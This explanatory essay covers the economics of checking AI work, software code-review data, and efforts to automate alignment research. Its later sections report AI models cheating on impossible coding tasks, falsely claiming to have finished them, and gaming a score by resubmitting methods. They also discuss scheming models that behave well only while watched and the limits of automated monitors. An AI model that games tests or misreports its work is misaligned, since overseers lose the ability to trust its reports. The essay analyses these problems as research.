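Better AI makes skipping the check more attractive. Skipping the $30 check saves money if a mistake costs the company less than $700 at 95% accuracy, or less than $3,100 at 99%. Skipping more checks as accuracy improves is sensible if the remaining mistakes are no worse than the earlier ones.

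A check that misses some mistakes is worth much less. If the $30 check catches half of them, it saves money over having no check only when a mistake costs more than $400. Above $580, the accountant is cheaper than the AI system with or without the check. These figures assume that the accountant never makes mistakes, so they somewhat favor the accountant.

### Cost to automate and cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this kind of comparison to the whole economy. They argue that as AI work becomes cheap, growth will depend mostly on how much of it people can check. In their model, the cost to automate a task is:

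*c<sub>A</sub>* = *H* / (*K<sub>C</sub>* × (*A* + *K<sub>IP</sub>*))

*H* is the task's complexity, roughly the number of hard-to-measure things that determine the right answer. *K<sub>C</sub>* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *K<sub>IP</sub>* is companies' private data. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

The cost to verify a result is:

*c<sub>H</sub>* = *w* × *t* / *S*

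Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a startup was a good bet. Experienced people can often predict the outcome without waiting for it, but they charge more. If an expert has four times the experience and earns eight times as much, the check costs twice as much.

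Firms automate a task if *c<sub>A</sub>* is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. They can afford to check it if *c<sub>H</sub>* is below their budget for checking. These two conditions create four zones of work, with examples added here:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone (data entry) | Runaway risk zone (a corporate strategy memo) |
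| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone (a stone wall) | Pure tacit zone (raising a child) |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect the gap to widen as computing power grows.

However, the gap is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 are in the safe zone, 20 in the runaway risk zone, 25 in the artisan zone and 25 in the tacit zone. AI can cheaply do 50 tasks and people can afford to check 55, so the gap is −5 points, even though 20 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the runaway risk zone is what matters. But in their equation for how AI systems drift away from what people want, the drift depends on the gap, and in this example the drift would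 be zero.

### Losing the people who can check

Experience comes from practice. In the simplified version of the model, people gain it by doing measurable work (*T<sub>m</sub>*) or by practicing in simulations (*T<sub>sim</sub>*), and lose a fraction *d* of it each year. In the long run it settles at:

*S* = (*T<sub>m</sub>* + *T<sub>sim</sub>*) / *d*

Suppose junior lawyers spend half their time on routine contracts, do no simulated practice and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI takes over most of the contracts and they spend only a fifth of their time on the rest, their experience settles at 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. At the same wage, a check then costs 2.5 times as much. Spending three-tenths of their time on equally good simulated practice would make up the loss.

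Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which senior experts who correct an AI system's work produce the data used to train it to replace them.

As early evidence, they cite payroll data showing a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The drop could be the start of the problem, but it doesn't show that the supply of experts has fallen. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) calculates that if 3.3% of senior workers leave each year, half of the eventual decline in their number would take about 21 years, counted from when the smaller groups of juniors reach senior jobs. Schools and employers might have time to find other ways to train people.

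The evidence on junior jobs is also mixed. Gan compared the employment of people aged 22–30 and 35–64 and found no clear effect, though the data don't capture slower hiring or people who never enter an occupation. He also cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI exposure and hiring shrinks sharply once they adjust for remote work.

### The harm from unchecked work

In the model, the harm from unchecked AI work is:

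*X<sub>A</sub>* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s<sub>v</sub>*) × *L<sub>a</sub>*

*L<sub>a</sub>* is the amount of AI work, *s<sub>v</sub>* is the share of it that people can check, and *τ* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the AI systems follow human intentions. If there are 1,000 units of AI work, people can check 60% of it, and *τ* is 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. If AI work grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the harm grows tenfold.

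Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because bad work can look good for a long time. One of their examples is code that passes every functional test but contains a hidden security weakness. The harm is an externality to the extent that other people bear it, as the bank did in the tax example.

They show that companies check too little when they bear only part of the harm, and recommend liability rules and mandatory insurance. In the tax example, a mistake costs $1,000 in total, so the company will pay for the $30 check only if it bears at least a quarter of the loss. If the check costs $90 instead, a company that bears more than 49% of the loss will go back to using an accountant. Stricter liability therefore increases checking when checks are cheap and reduces automation when they are expensive.

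Companies might also compete to take on this risk. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini told Murray that the companies that can understand and underwrite the risks will be the ones that profit.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

The formulas imply that, with enough computing power, every task becomes cheap to automate. They also imply that people who lose experience can afford to check fewer tasks, which lowers the maximum share of AI work they can check.

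The conclusion that AI will produce work faster than people can check it depends on a more questionable assumption, that more computing power lowers the cost to automate a task but not the cost for humans to verify it. Human checking capacity barely grows in the model because of this assumption. When Catalini and colleagues let AI systems do the checking, more computing power drives the cost to verify toward zero too.

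They still expect more harm in this case, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. To represent this, they multiply the rate of drift by a penalty "much greater than 1", but they don't estimate the penalty. Suppose AI checkers shrink the measured gap from 0.20 to 0.05. Under the equation, AI systems then follow human intentions better if the penalty is below 4 and worse if it is above 4. Model graders do make correlated errors, but nobody knows whether the penalty for a typical job is 2 or 20.

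The limit on human checking also depends partly on how verification is defined. When programmers write an automatic test for a fault that reviewers used to look for, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check from verification to execution. The verification that remains is work that machines can't yet check, so computing power is unlikely to speed it up much.

The model also assumes that unchecked work adds nothing to output, even when it is done as intended. In the example with 1,000 units, people check 600, and 40 of the unchecked units do harm. The other 360 follow human intentions but still add nothing to output. In the tax example, by contrast, 80% of the unchecked returns are right, and the company benefits from them.

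Waiting may cost less than the model implies. In the formula, verifying a result that takes ten years to appear costs ten times as much as verifying one that takes a year. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker is responsible for the outcome the whole time. That is reasonable for an investor, but a weather service can wait a day to score its rain forecast at almost no cost.

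People also don't always need to check everything. An accounting firm with 10,000 AI-written tax returns could check 400 at random for $12,000, instead of all of them for $300,000. If 20% of the returns contain mistakes, the sample would usually estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. The firm could then decide whether the system is good enough to use, but it wouldn't find the mistakes in the other 9,600 returns. Sampling works well when mistakes are common and mild, but it can miss rare mistakes that would be disastrous.

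### Checking at a software company

The best direct evidence on checking capacity comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The developers had AI coding tools with no spending limits.

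Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. After adjusting for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

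These percentages hide a large increase in the amount of human review. If the shares and the growth figures cover the same periods, every 100 pull requests at the start correspond to roughly the following:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

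People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, so checking capacity grew. However, many of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss security weaknesses and code that is hard to maintain, the kinds of hidden harm that Catalini and colleagues worry about. It may also be that most of the skipped reviews weren't worth doing, since a company can often undo a bad code change quickly and a mistake may do little harm.

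Surveys and open-source data give a similar but less clear picture. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the data by contributor eliminated the gap. AI can also help reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews.

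The number of scientific reviews can keep up with the number of papers while the reviews perhaps become less thorough. Gan found that papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had received about four reviews each since 2021, even as submissions grew. But reviews became shorter after 2022, and reviewers reported less confidence in them.

### Much more code, slightly more software

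If a company doesn't cut back on checking, work may pile up waiting to be checked. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for such bottlenecks among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

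| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks at stages where people still do much of the work, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

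A simplified version with a single stage shows how strong this effect is. Let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

*Y* = (0.5*x*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The full model has several stages and AI can help at more than one of them, so these numbers are only an illustration.

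Checking is probably only one of the bottlenecks. Someone also has to decide what to build, fit the parts together and prepare the release. Developers may save smaller changes more often, or put more into each release, and either would make the gap look bigger than it is.

Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces combined, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. The added apps may be bad, or users may not have found them yet, and reviewing code faster wouldn't solve either problem.

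### When checks grow with the work

How much extra AI work overwhelms the checkers depends on how much of the checking is automatic. Gan gives a formula for the share of work that gets checked:

*φ* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*)

*m* is the share of checking that a machine can do, *V* is the human capacity for checking, *G* is the amount of work and *κ* is the human effort needed for each piece. The share can't exceed 100%. Suppose people have time for half of the checks that machines can't do, and then the amount of work doubles:

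| Share of checking that is automatic | Checked before | Checked after the work doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A program rewritten in another programming language can be easy to check because it should do what the original did. Developers can often reuse the old tests, or run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A program with few tests is much harder to convert safely, even if an AI system can rewrite it just as fast.

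Checking mathematical proofs written by an AI system can take people a lot of work or relatively little, depending on how the proofs are written. If they are in ordinary English, specialists have to read every argument, so checking twice as many proofs takes roughly twice the work. If they are in Lean, a computer checks the proofs and people only have to check the statements of the theorems, so a second batch would mostly need more computer time.

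### Jobs that do and jobs that judge

If checking is scarce, AI should reduce demand for people who produce work more than for people who judge it. To test this, Gan had a language model score 19,265 O\*NET tasks by how much they involve execution, such as drafting a report, or evaluation, such as deciding whether the report is correct. On 200 random tasks, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four people's scores. The four people's scores correlated with one another at only 0.52 on average.

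Between 2019 and 2025, white-collar occupations with an execution share 10 percentage points higher had about 7% less employment growth. But the same pattern appears in every period since 2012, including years well before generative AI, and Gan found no clear change after 2022. Among occupations in the same broad family, such as legal or management jobs, the difference shrinks to about 1.4%.

Gan also compared the same occupation across industries that had adopted AI to different degrees. From 2022 to 2025, execution-heavy occupations shrank faster in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. This fits the prediction, but several other results weaken it:

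- The estimate for 2016–2019 was about as large, though not statistically significant.
- The estimate for 2019–2025 as a whole was zero.
- The pattern disappeared when Gan measured AI adoption by the share of employment instead of the share of firms.
- Sectors that used more AI also used more of other software, and the data can't separate the two.

Gan concludes that the evidence for an effect of AI adoption is weak. Even a strong result would provide little evidence about the time or effort that checking takes, because Gan's measure records only whether a person judges work. Like the RL Feasibility Index, the measure is based on descriptions of tasks. It counts both proofreading and medical diagnosis as evaluation, but a proofreader can confirm a spelling in seconds, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

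## Can research be automated when its success cannot be observed?

Results in AI research vary widely in how easy they are to check. An engineer trying to train a small language model faster can time each version of the training code and check that the finished model is as good as before. Someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release has no equivalent measurement. They can collect test results, but the decision depends on how well those results apply to situations nobody has tested.

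AI agents already do well when there is a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several experiments in which agents outperformed human experts, including one on training a small language model faster. Agents have also become good at repeating finished research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

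### A judgment as the product

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and some researchers hope that AI agents will eventually do most of it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines one version of this plan. In this version, agents of one generation help people study the next. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new model, which then helps assess its own successor.

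Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research, because the assessment could be convincing but mistaken. Their argument depends on how well people can judge different kinds of work:

| Kind of task | What makes it easy or hard to judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Success is verifiable and experts agree on it | Proving a theorem |
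| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | The criteria are hard to write down, but people judge well | Saying whether a photo shows a bus |
| Hard-to-supervise and fuzzy | There are no clear criteria, and human judgment is systematically flawed | Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one |

The word "systematically" matters here, because adding reviewers doesn't correct an error that they all tend to make.

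### When the test would be the failure

Researchers can't always answer a question by observing the outcome, because some outcomes are too dangerous to allow. To find out directly whether a model would misuse control of a power grid, a company would have to give it that control. If the model misused it, the test would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Safety researchers therefore rely on proxy measures. They test whether a model is honest in conversation, study weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and look for warning signs in a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to a more capable model when more is at stake. A scheming model would make this harder to judge, because it would have a reason to behave well only while someone is watching.

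In most sciences, an error can last for a while without serious harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. This mistake did little harm, though it lasted for decades until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to drop the idea. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents need to do this kind of research reliably the first time.

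How widely this argument applies depends on whether developers can recover from the first serious failure. If a chatbot flatters its users, the developer can notice the complaints and retrain it. The argument is strongest for models that could do irreversible harm or prevent people from correcting them.

### Adding up evidence that shares an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such models behave.

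Suppose developers start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming than if it is. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. That lowers the odds of scheming to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that, even after seeing the results, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers therefore provide no information. In that case the probability of scheming is still 20%. The overall probability is:

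0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

This figure is about 80 times the first estimate, although none of the ten papers reported its result incorrectly. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it, but a single paper that tested the theory itself could be more useful than all of them.

Researchers may not know which assumptions their papers share. Agents that share a model, training data and training process may also make the same mistakes. People who assess other complex systems for safety have begun to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think these methods could help.

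### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers also misjudge evidence, so the case against automation depends on whether agents' errors are worse or harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of the agents' errors.

The first is optimization pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers catch, a similar set of reports will contain 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. Reviewers will now find 18 errors instead of 100, so the work will seem more than five times better, but the errors they miss will have fallen only from 100 to 82.

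Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under evaluation that it is being tested. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a reviewer who is used to human work might check the statistics and never read the file names.

A third reason is that a solution for very advanced AI might rely on concepts or arguments that people can't follow. Finally, work by many copies of one model is likely to be more correlated than work by many people, which makes the problem of shared assumptions worse. The volume of AI-written research could add to these problems by pressuring reviewers to work quickly.

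Some of these concerns are better supported than others. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that they will become harder to catch is a prediction that depends on agents improving faster than the methods for checking them.

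### Two remedies and what they lack

One remedy is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. Training on mathematics and code relies on the same kind of transfer, but transfer to designing honesty tests is much harder to check, and impossible to confirm if nobody can tell a good test from a bad one. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may also learn to predict their flaws.

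The other remedy is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of them break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a single point of disagreement that a person can judge.

Bowkis and colleagues see two open problems with this approach. Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgments, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The answers are also hard to combine, because each answer in a safety assessment is a probability, not a step that can be proven as in a logical argument, and existing methods can't properly combine probabilities that depend on each other.

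Researchers can study both remedies on questions whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise tasks that experts can judge, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. These experiments could show which methods help people catch errors. They would be less informative about problems that no expert can judge.

### Judging the work and the worker

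The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Output-focused evaluation, as he calls it, examines the research itself, for example by rerunning an agent's experiment and looking for gaps in its reasoning. Process-focused evaluation examines the system that produced the research, for example by studying how the agent behaves on questions whose answers researchers know and whether it tends to mislead them. Carlsmith thinks the two together may be enough, even where neither would be alone.

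People already combine the two when they rely on experts. A patient can't check a surgeon's plan in detail, but she can ask for an explanation and look up the surgeon's training and record. Carlsmith also thinks agents could begin with experimental work, which is easier to evaluate, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating more conceptual work.

Evaluating both the output and the process of research helps more when the two evaluations miss different errors. Suppose reviewing the output catches 80% of serious errors and examining the process catches 70%. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of serious errors escape both. But if the process examination also misses every error that the output review misses, 20% escape both, the same share as with output review alone.

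Carlsmith's approach might not catch the kind of error that worries AISI. An agent with a sincere but mistaken view of how models behave could do well on known questions, show no sign of dishonesty and write a paper that its reviewers find convincing. The evaluation of the agent and the review of its paper would then both miss the error. Carlsmith's approach is more promising for detecting deliberate deception or carelessness, because these are more likely to show up elsewhere in the agent's behavior.

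### Ten failures that researchers could measure

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) that agents could do one kind of safety research well. They gave the agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, inventing facts, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

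For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see and build on one another's methods and scores.

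Each fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 0.4. An ordinary average would rank the first method higher, at 0.53.

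Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvements were real in several ways:

- They kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one for all ten faults.
- They used Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behavior in simulated conversations. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.
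- They applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks remained.
- They disqualified any method that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Several different measures of the same fault were therefore important to the result, and people had chosen and validated them in advance.

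The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted any. This comparison favors the agents, because people had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas. Each agent result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that agents can search through many promising methods for people to refine, not that agents are better researchers.

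A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The two models may differ more than these scores suggest, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this audit, which covers only ten of the things Anthropic wants from a model.

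These results don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing measurable faults. Researchers can use a score to track progress in reducing deception on a set of tests, but they have no such score for deciding whether the remaining deception makes the model too dangerous to release. The study shows that tasks with measurable progress cover a useful part of safety research. But for a fault nobody has thought of, there would be no benchmark to improve on and no hidden benchmark to check the improvement against.

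### Two papers that their authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. They obtained two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and additional computing power for experiments.

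The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It avoids leaked answers because the findings weren't online. The reviewers had also spent months on the same question.

| Criterion | Paper on personalities | Paper on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
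| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected before the test that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

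The reviewers rejected the papers mainly because the agents had shown poor scientific judgment. The agents chose small or artificial datasets without a good reason and drew conclusions that didn't follow from their evidence. One agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

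The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but gave up on them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

Feedback didn't solve the problem. The agents could request reviews of their drafts from another AI system, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later identified, including the hand-picked data. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

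Kirgis and colleagues say this might mean that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it, but they can't confirm it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If AI is better at judging research, developers could use its reviews as a training score.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

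Experts easily spotted the errors in these papers, so they are not the kind that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. Agents would be more dangerous if they wrote well enough to satisfy such reviewers but still drew general conclusions from a few failed attempts. Few safety assessments will have a reviewer who has already spent months on the same question.

### How much of its research does Claude lead?

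It is also hard to measure how much research AI has already taken over. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

| Level | What the AI system does |
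|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, from finding the problem to deploying a solution, without a person |

According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

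Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records, such as Slack messages. They could overrate Claude's contribution for the same reasons that model graders sometimes overrate their own work, or because an agent's report exaggerates what it did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

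A constant error rate probably doesn't explain the increase. If the rating model had wrongly labeled 10% of the work Claude didn't lead as led by Claude, the February figure would have been at least about 10%, not below 1%. But the error rate could have grown, because borderline cases between "collaborates" and "leads" were probably rare in February and common in August, and a lenient rater would make more mistakes on those.

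The share of tasks led by AI can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted research tasks and AI leads one of them. If agents then take on 33 small tasks nobody had bothered with before, AI leads 34 of 133 tasks, or about 26%, while people still lead the same 99.

Anthropic's figures on supervision are similarly hard to interpret. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor rarely detected it when they did. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

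Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and check measurements like these. The evaluators could estimate the model grader's errors, as with any such grader, by having people rate a random sample of the tasks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation of about 11 weeks into a related question, whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

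Anthropic employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity isn't the same as the speed of the whole company. If AI made half of the steps in a project 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

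METR's estimate mostly covers the measurable parts of research. The benchmarks use tasks that are easy to verify, so METR warns that they may exaggerate the real improvement. The benchmarks can't show whether Anthropic has become faster at deciding which experiments are worth running or judging whether a model is safe.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. METR had access to the redacted material, but says much of it had several plausible interpretations.
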